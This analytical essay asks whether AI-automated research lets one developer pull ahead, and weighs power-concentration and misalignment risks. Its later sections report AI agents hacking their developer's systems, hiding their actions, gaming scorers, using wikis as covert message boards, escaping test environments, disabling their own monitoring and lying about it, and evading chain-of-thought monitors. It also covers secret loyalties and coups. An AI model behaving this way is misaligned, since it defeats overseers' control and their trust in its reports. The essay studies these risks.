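These figures are all backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 used the trend lines to predict that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. This lag was longer than the backward-looking one because the American trend line was steeper. The forecast relied on a converted score for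 Mythos Preview because Epoch AI hadn't published a score for the model.

The choice of tests makes at least as much difference. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, but similar in cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. So on CAISI's tests the lag was about two months shorter in cybersecurity than overall, while in Epoch AI's figures the cybersecurity lag appears longer than the overall one.

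Old tests can hide a gap between models once the best ones answer nearly every question correctly, because a better model then has little room to score higher and followers' scores end up close to its own. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, for this reason in September. Revisions to an index also make scores from different months hard to compare. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the Intelligence Index at the start of September and 53 in late October, after Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests.

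Developers can also tune a model to public tests by training it on very similar tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks. It estimates that open models lag by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and by eight to ten months on private ones.

In another example, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported on 23 October that the model scored 55 points on the Intelligence Index, only 3 behind Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced a version of the index with mostly private questions or answers, and the gap between the two models grew to 12 points. The new version also gave more weight to scientific work, so tuning may not explain the whole change. Kimi scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 68% for Opus 5.5.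 But it ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

### Do gaps close in cycles?

Two readings of the record lead to different expectations about automated research. One is the cyclical view of Cloutier and colleagues at the research company SemiAnalysis, in which each new method opens only a temporary gap. They measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each period. In the reasoning period, open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview. In the agent period, open models took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time roughly halves with each period.

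Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and by the time followers match the first model of a period, the frontier has moved past it. Followers caught up faster in the agent period than in the reasoning period, but leading developers also released new models more often, every 51 days on average instead of every 120. They had time for about two releases while open models caught up with o1-preview, and about three while open models caught up with Opus 4.5.

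In February, Lambert (2026) argued in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that open models' lag behind closed ones was holding steady at about six months. Every four to six months, a new open model prompts claims that the gap has almost closed, and then the closed developers release something better. He thought a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. He also expected followers to stay closest in coding, where there is plenty of public data and software can check the answers.

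Raschka's figures fit a fluctuating lag better than one that keeps halving. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 and Ergo 175. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, had extrapolated the shrinking lag to its end in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Raschka found the best open-weight model to be three months behind on that day.

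Lambert was surprised that the American leaders' much greater resources hadn't widened their lead. He suggested that this might be because each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute.

That can't be the whole explanation. In data Epoch AI published in May, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less training compute than GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a model trained with that much less compute should score about 16 points lower. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Even if ordinary software progress made training ten times more efficient each year, it would have offset only about a threefold difference in compute over that time. Moonshot probably made up the rest through some combination of good engineering, distillation and tuning to the tests.

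In the cyclical view, automated research would be another new method. The first company to master it would jump ahead, and the others would catch up once they learned how it was done. In the steady-lag view, it would be another advantage in resources, and such advantages have so far given leaders only a few months. On the compounding argument, automation is different because it also speeds up the search for the next method, so the leader could open another gap before its rivals had closed the first.

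### Did automation widen the lead in 2026?

AI took over much more of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, but no developer opened a large public lead. This is evidence against strong compounding so far. If a modest advantage in automation were enough to leave rivals behind within months, at least one of the companies should have begun to pull ahead.

The fast following of 2023 to 2026 is much weaker evidence against a slower effect. METR's figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. If a leader gets this speedup in the imitation model from earlier and its follower gets no help from AI, a three-month lag grows to only about 3.5 months after half a year and 4.3 months after a year. Nobody could detect this growth with public benchmarks, because estimates of Kimi K3's lag alone differ by almost five months.

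The capability gap is a more sensitive measure. In the same example, it doubles within half a year because the leader makes more progress during each month of lag. If the gap on Epoch AI's index had doubled from 8 points to 16, people would have noticed. But Epoch AI published its average in May, when the rapid growth in automation at Anthropic had just begun.

The example also assumes that only the leader automates. But several developers adopted similar tools at about the same time, so their close competition in 2026 can't show how strong the feedback is.

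There was some public evidence that Anthropic was pulling away. In scaling01's analysis, its ECI scores were rising by 25 points a year, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. But excluding the converted score for Mythos Preview lowered Anthropic's rate to 18.1, and by November OpenAI was only a few points behind on the Intelligence Index.

### Unreleased models

The gap may be wider than it appears from public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

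Some results from these models are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results.

The report doesn't show that either company leads the other. Mills describes powerful private models at both, and nobody has published results for the two on the same tests. The report also doesn't reveal what private models Google or the Chinese developers have. But it does suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could be further ahead of everyone else than a comparison of released models implies.

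Delays between training and release are not new. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate about 114 days between the end of training for Mythos and the release of Claude Fable 5. The shorter delay could still hide as much progress, since 114 days at twice the speed equal 228 days at the old speed. Delays distort the measured lag only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. scaling01 thinks they do, and that their more thorough safety testing might make the true lag behind American companies a month longer than the measured one.

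In the summer, scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that releasing them would end talk of catching up. The release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September partly tested this claim. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 64 days later, but on HLE-Diamond Fable 5.1 scored 60% to Kimi's 37%, so here too, whether Kimi has caught up depends on the test.

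### What each side should expect next

| If this is right | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's automated research is compounding faster than rivals can copy or automate | Lengthens | Grows quickly |
| All the main developers are accelerating together | Stays about the same | Grows |
| Feedback is weak, or copying keeps pace with it | Goes up and down within its recent range | Opens and closes |

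In the first case, one company should stay in first place through several rounds of releases, its margin on private tests should grow, and rivals should remain behind even after learning its main methods. A lag of close to a year between leading closed developers would be strong evidence for this case, because there has been no comparable lag since GPT-4.

In the second case, the acceleration would show only in the gap in scores. Raschka's figures contain a possible early sign of it. The best closed models took 84 days to gain 14 points, from Ergo's score to Kimi K3.1 Pro's, and then at most 93 days to gain another 31. But a single strong release could produce the same pattern, and a point may not mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

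The cyclical and steady-lag views both belong to the third case, but they imply different lags. If catch-up times keep halving, open models should match the first model of the next period in about two and a half to three months. Lambert forecasts that they will be six to nine months behind the frontier. He has since written that closed developers could pull ahead by continuing to train a model on feedback from its users, which Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls the first clear technical area that they could dominate. If they do, the lag might lengthen because they have more customers, even without automated research.

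## If one developer pulls far ahead, which risk grows?

If automation gave one developer a lead of a year or more, the risk of concentrated power would rise almost automatically, because a few people would control abilities that nobody else had. The effect on misalignment risk is harder to predict, because the developer would have time to be careful, but the automation that put it ahead would also make its systems harder to check.

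### From better models to power over people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can frustrate a ruler by refusing. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit and let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in cyber operations, weapons design, political strategy and persuasion.

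A wide lead would give one company sole access to such systems. If AI in 2030 needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work, Davidson and colleagues calculate that the largest company could run between one million and ten billion copies. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide.

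Access could also narrow within the company. A developer would probably withhold its most dangerous capabilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public and most of its own staff. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted use, and so could a head of state, citing national security. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs. If AI did the research, senior managers might be the only people with access, and outsiders might not find out how capable the systems had become.

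These few people could also use AI to replace staff who might refuse an order. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, because managers think stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity. The chief executive can then tell these systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of AI, which would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until an army deployed systems that would obey the executive. Researchers have already trained simple "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but secretly giving a major model such a loyalty would have been very difficult in 2025.

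Auditors would have a hard time finding a hidden loyalty in the leader's AI if that AI was much better than their own. Armed forces that wanted the best AI would also depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy from several, but this would offer little protection if the other suppliers had to use the leader's AI to develop their own products.

### Why software acceleration concentrates power

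The leader's power also depends on what drives the acceleration. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three ways AI could speed up its own progress. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the robots and factories that make more chips. They expect software to come first, because AI companies can automate that work without physical equipment and can train a new model in about three months.

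| What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to make the new chips | About 75% | Also companies in the chip supply chain, in countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands |
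| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years, to build factories | About 90% | Also much of heavy industry, including in China and the Gulf states |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these percentages very rough, and the estimates leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. If better software is enough, one company could pull ahead with the chips it already has. If it also needs better chips, it depends on chipmakers, which can refuse to cooperate or can sell the same chips to its rivals. Acceleration through software alone would therefore concentrate power most, but by these estimates it is also the least likely to sustain itself.

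In the paper's "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold, roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then slows until hardware catches up. The leader would have far better AI than anyone else for a time, but it would still depend on other companies' factories, and rivals could catch up while it waited for hardware.

### How large would the lead have to be, and for how long?

Very small forces have overthrown governments. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mention coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana. Such coups work when the rest of the army doesn't intervene, and even then they may not last. French troops restored Gabon's president within days. Coups are also rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to stay loyal. Part of an army can be enough to take over a fragile state, but these examples are weak evidence of how many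 drones it would take to seize power in the United States.

The paper describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three of them require the armed forces to have already deployed autonomous weapons, which the plotters could direct through a badly designed chain of command, control through secret loyalties, or hack. The fourth is to build a private force quickly and in secret, which takes robots and factories. A company could therefore be years ahead in software and still be unable to use any of these methods against an army of human soldiers unless it first made its own weapons. Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive would be more likely to build a large industrial business openly and convert it to weapons production if the government tried to break it up.

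How long a developer would have to stay ahead to seize power depends on the method. Once autonomous weapons were common, hackers with much better AI might need only a brief lead. A secret loyalty planted in AI systems during a short lead could outlast the lead, although rivals that caught up would also have better AI to look for it.

Industrial power takes much longer to build. In the earlier imitation model, suppose the leader does research five times as fast as before and its follower has not automated. If the leader's software then stopped improving, the follower would catch up in about 16 months, or about seven if it automated its own research as soon as the leader stalled. A chip factory takes years to build, so the leader could lose its software advantage before turning it into an industrial one, unless its AI made construction much faster.

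A head of state with sole access to the best AI for strategy, law and propaganda might not need force to seize power. They could win elections with precisely targeted messages, prosecute selected opponents and find legal grounds for emergency powers. A company has no public office to abuse, but if it kept a monopoly for long enough, it could legally buy up most of the economy, an extreme case of decisive economic advantage. The government could tax it, regulate it or break it up, though competition lawsuits often take years.

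The leader would need more to dominate other countries than to take over its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military advantage. A cyberweapon that could destroy another country's infrastructure would give its owner great influence, but a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate. A "strategic monopoly", close to what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, would also require preventing nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every hidden submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down missiles. AI might design the equipment for this, but someone would still have to build and deploy it without provoking an attack.

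### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is far ahead has time to stop when it finds a problem. In the same example, the leader could halt all progress for those 16 months without being overtaken. Before it automated, it could have halted for less than four months. It could also cut its pace by 88%, to the speed of the follower's own research, and keep its lead as long as the follower didn't automate.

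The leading developer could use the time to test its models, study how they work internally or retrain one that had developed suspicious aims. AI could do much of this work too. If safety research also became five times as fast, the developer could do in 16 months what would have taken more than six years at the old speed. But it would have to rely on its AI systems to study whether similar systems were reliable.

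*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that officials in a close race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton set a limit of three in a million for the risk that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A developer with a wide lead could keep its risk much closer to Compton's limit.

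A developer with a large lead might still choose not to be cautious. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that the prospect of lasting dominance could lead states to take bigger risks, and a project already close to dominance might be the most tempted. The leader might also underestimate its lead because it can't see its rivals' unreleased models, or fear that someone would steal its work during a pause. OpenAI halted some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in July 2026, which shows that a company will sometimes stop even when its rivals are close. A halt of many months would be a far greater sacrifice, and no leading developer has tried one.

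### Why a lead could make misalignment worse

Fast research leaves less time for checks. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an excellent AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Suppose a developer produces a new generation of AI every six months and tests each one for six weeks. At ten times the speed, a new generation would appear every 18 days. If testing still took six weeks, two more generations would be ready before the first had been fully tested.

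Institutions outside the company would have the same problem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there would be no time for slow trial and error. Well-aligned superintelligence could solve some of the resulting problems, it argues, but others would arrive first. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers can't run repeated large-scale tests of the later stages of automated research without risking the disaster they want to prevent. They believe that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if people started fully autonomous AI research at full speed with the best safeguards of 2025. This is a judgement about how unreliable those safeguards were, not a calculated probability.

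The leader's systems would also get less independent scrutiny. When several companies have models of similar quality, an evaluator can use one company's model to examine another's. If one company is far ahead, the evaluator has to use a weaker model or use the leader's own systems to check one another. Evaluators already depend heavily on developers' cooperation, as METR did at Anthropic.

A single flaw could also spread widely. If the leader's AI researchers were all copies of one model, every copy would share any hidden aim in that model and could build it into its successors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this process for loyalties that a person plants deliberately, and compare these with hidden aims that arise by accident in training. An accidental aim might be less likely to survive retraining, because nobody would have designed it to. But the company's executives would not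 know about it, and no other developer would have an equally capable AI that could detect it.

### How one risk could turn into the other

If the leader's AI were misaligned, it could gain all the advantages that make a wide lead dangerous in human hands, and nobody else would have systems good enough to contain it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a coup staged with AI that only pretends to be loyal. The coup might well succeed at first, but the AI could then take power from the people who used it.

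The plotters would make this easier. To keep their plan secret, they would have to exclude colleagues and regulators who might notice that the AI was behaving strangely. They would also have to give it control of weapons or computer networks, and remove any safeguards that stopped it from helping with a coup. A misaligned system that could not have got this far alone might get everything it needed from people who trusted it.

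Good alignment wouldn't remove the danger of concentrated power, since a perfectly obedient system would also obey someone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse such orders, even from their own executives. Some of their other proposals would help with both risks. For example, an audit for secret loyalties might also find an aim that arose by accident. But the two goals can conflict. Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted people makes theft and misuse less likely, but it also gives those people the exclusive access that a coup would require. Davidson and colleagues want several independent organisations to have access to the best models, which would reduce the power that comes with a lead without slowing the leader's research.

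### Would the leader's own government step in?

The US government has shown that it can take a leading company's best models off the market in an evening. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it cut off every customer.

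Anthropic's lead doesn't appear to be why the government acted. The order gave no specific reason, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the government was concerned about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

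The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, GovCon Wire reported. It then lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to its models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

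These measures would do little to reduce a lead built on automated research. The June order kept customers and foreign employees away from the models, but it didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using them to develop better ones. Rivals also couldn't distil or study the models while they were off the market. To shrink a lead, a government would have to limit the leading company's own use of its models and chips, or make it share them.

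### Moving the power to the state

Government control could also leave power just as concentrated, with officials in charge instead of executives. The June order came soon after an executive order had set up an officially voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Four days before the withdrawal, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relied on broad presidential discretion and was meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and court review. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog suggests that export-control law was a strained basis for the withdrawal, partly because the government had rescinded the rule that would have covered model weights.

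Critics on both the left and right concluded that the United States now had a licensing system that no law had established. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made this argument in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework for frontier models in early August but declined to publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

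Unlike a company, a government that controlled the leading developer would already have an army, a police force and the power to make its orders legally binding. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and they think that merging a country's AI projects under the government could create a lead of many years. Democratic governments are subject to elections, courts and legislatures, and companies have no real equivalent. Those checks work only if courts and legislators know what the government is doing with its AI, which is difficult when the rules are secret.

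### Would rival states stop the leader?

A state-backed lead would also look more threatening to other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving one state a strategic monopoly, because every country would be in danger if the project lost control of its AI, and rivals would be at that state's mercy if it didn't.

The paper calls the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying on the project, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, it could attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader couldn't prevent this, because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles and underground ones would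 take years longer to build. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* make this less certain. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Governments have often considered preventive attacks on dangerous projects, then decided against them or achieved only a delay. Attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country would be even more dangerous.

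Rivals would also have to notice the lead in time. They can see a new data centre in satellite images, but a company that automated its research on chips it already had might show few outward signs. As its AI improved, the company might also get better at defending its networks and sabotaging its rivals.

Sabotage would become less effective the longer rivals waited. To erase the lead, a rival that hadn't automated would have to halt the leader's work for as long as the leader could safely pause, and that period is four times as long once the leader has automated and pulled far ahead. Rivals would therefore have the strongest reason to attack early, when they would know least about whether a dangerous lead was coming. To reduce the risk of a mistaken attack, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states let one another inspect their AI projects. They hope that AI inspectors could eventually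 examine a project's code and report only whether it had kept to the agreed limits, without revealing anything useful to a competitor.

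## If rivals stay close, which risk grows?

If several developers automate their research at about the same time, misalignment risk is likely to grow, because none can hold back a system it has doubts about for long without falling behind. Close rivals can also catch one another's mistakes, however, which offsets some of that risk. Power-concentration risk grows less, since no single company has abilities that the others lack, but a few evenly matched companies could still hold a great deal of power over everyone else.

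### Why caution costs more in a close race

A close race mainly weakens what Joe Carlsmith calls "capability restraint", the ability to hold back more capable AI when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks that developing advanced AI safely depends on this restraint, on progress in safety research and on evaluating risks well.

In the imitation model, how long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends on how fast its follower can copy. Suppose both do research five times as fast as before automation. If copying is no faster than it used to be, the leader can stop for about 3.8 months before the follower overtakes it. If copying is also five times as fast, it can stop for only a little over three weeks. A leader that halted for six weeks to test a new model would therefore keep its lead in the first case but not in the second.

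A company that falls behind may also lose customers and investors, and with them the money for chips. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down. But competition has driven much of their progress, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and the White House doesn't want to lose its edge over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can produce "a race to the bottom" on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises most of Amodei's plan but agrees with him about the incentives.

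In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, a few days after Anthropic, the other leading company, had insisted that its own safeguards were strong enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI resumed smaller training runs after two weeks but held back a large one until 28 August. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, and in late October that model was one point behind Anthropic's best on the Intelligence Index. This suggests that a company can pause for a few weeks in a close race without falling far behind.

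### More developers, more chances of failure

If five developers are level, all of them have systems capable enough to cause certain kinds of harm, and carelessness at any one company is enough to cause a disaster. Only the leader has such systems when it is far ahead.

If each of the five companies has a 4% chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures are unrelated, the chance of at least one is about 18%. If one company halves its own risk by working more slowly, that falls only to about 17%. If all five do so, it falls to just under 10%. A company that slows down alone therefore bears all the disadvantages of the delay but leaves most of the danger in place, which is the main argument for slowing down by agreement.

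In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company's own systems and then into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and software. Some tried to conceal what they had done, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The agents also tried to hack the software that scored their performance. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. This is his own forecast, and OpenAI is the main competitor of his company, Anthropic. He also wrote that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

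Other developers' models have misbehaved in related ways. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also found models escaping from their test environments. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most involved Claude Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't establish which company's models are safer.

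More developers may soon have such models. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's prediction that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable capabilities. If an open-source model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, its developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

A fast field also leaves everyone less time for testing. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a six-week test would take about four-fifths of the average interval between leading developers' recent releases. Shared advances could shorten that interval further by speeding up the whole field, as in Burtsev's model. A careful developer then has to test less, run its tests while it trains the next model, or sell an older model than its rivals do. Outside evaluators have even less time because they must examine several companies' models at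 once.

### When rivals check one another

Competition can also reduce misalignment risk, because rivals have a reason to look for one another's mistakes. Scribner reports that independent security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in July. A close competitor's model was evidently good enough to help find flaws in OpenAI's security, and outsiders might have had no such tool if OpenAI had been years ahead.

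But rivals rarely see what happens inside another company. Reuters, not a competitor, revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests. According to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*, OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had been using wikis as improvised message boards, and said the industry had no clear standards for disclosing such behaviour. Competitors would find it even harder to expose a failure in a model that a company used only internally.

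Developers can also copy one another's safety methods. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says he encourages this by asking people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few people have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In a similar recent case, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, including offices, badges and laptops, and Altman then said OpenAI would do the same.

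Amodei admits that this strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging its competitors to race on capabilities as well as on safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race on capabilities. He adds, and Amodei accepts, that a company can set an example from second place.

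Finally, close rivals can supply AI systems that check each other's work. This works well if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose a model that monitors AI agents misses 10% of their dangerous actions. If a second monitor from another company also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. But if half of each model's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 5% get past both. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot would hardly help.

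Models from different companies could share blind spots for several reasons. Their developers use similar training methods and much of the same public text, and some distil one another's models. Scribner writes that researchers have found some unwanted traits can pass from one model to another through training data. If several developers reward their models for high scores, for instance, all the models might learn to deceive whatever scores them. The test escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fit this explanation, but they could have had separate causes.

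Monitoring can fail even without a shared flaw if the model being monitored is good at hiding its reasoning. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions but had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade monitors. It could also evade a rival's model reading the same chain of thought.

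### How developers behaved in 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, only weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. OpenAI was giving up a valuable product. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

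So a developer will sometimes withhold a model even when its rivals are close. But this was a fairly easy case. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that lies to its users and ignores their instructions is also a bad product, so withholding it served both safety and profit. A better test would be a model that customers liked but that failed a less visible safety check.

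OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself, and it confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported it. A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it for research. Jain said that development had to be safe inside the company too, and OpenAI says it now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

In October, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but it had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that a leading developer can't yet rely on its agents to leave safeguards alone during ordinary work. They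 don't show that competition caused the problem, or that OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of companies that publish less. Publishing the cases gave other developers a chance to look for the same fault, though it hurt OpenAI's reputation somewhat.

On the morning of 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown, and by evening Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its general direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 people at American frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

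The call is good evidence that the companies' leaders consider the pace dangerous, or at least want to appear to. It is much weaker evidence that they will slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, but his proposal to limit the pace of progress depended on other companies and governments. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

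Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models in the next two and a half months. These releases don't prove that the companies ignored the call, because Amodei had said that progress would still seem fast, and release dates are a poor measure of research speed. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei was proposing a law that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement. No public measurement yet shows any of the four companies deliberately slowing its research.

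Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown would help preserve its lead, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to want one as well as a safety reason. This motive does less to explain why OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI supported a slowdown, because they were not in first place. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules, since members of Congress were already demanding action.

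### Can close rivals still concentrate power?

Close competition limits what any one company can do. If a company threatens to withdraw its AI, its customers can buy from another. Armies and auditors don't have to rely on a single company's AI either. An AI-enabled coup would be harder to stage, because other organisations would have AI that could help them resist. But these checks only work if the companies are truly independent, and they only protect people who have access to the rival systems.

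A few companies might hold power together. They wouldn't need a secret agreement if they all wanted the same things, such as low taxes or rules that small competitors couldn't afford to follow. A government that wanted to discipline one company could turn to another only if the other would accept different terms. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei included AI companies in a list of dangers from AI in January 2026, although he found it "somewhat awkward" to say so as the head of one.

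Efforts to reduce misalignment risk could make this problem worse. An agreement among leading developers on how fast to improve their products is the kind of agreement competition law usually exists to prevent. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said OpenAI could start addressing safety without an antitrust exemption. Companies can share test results or accept the same evaluators without much effect on competition, but a private agreement on the pace of research would give them joint control over a technology that everyone else depends on.

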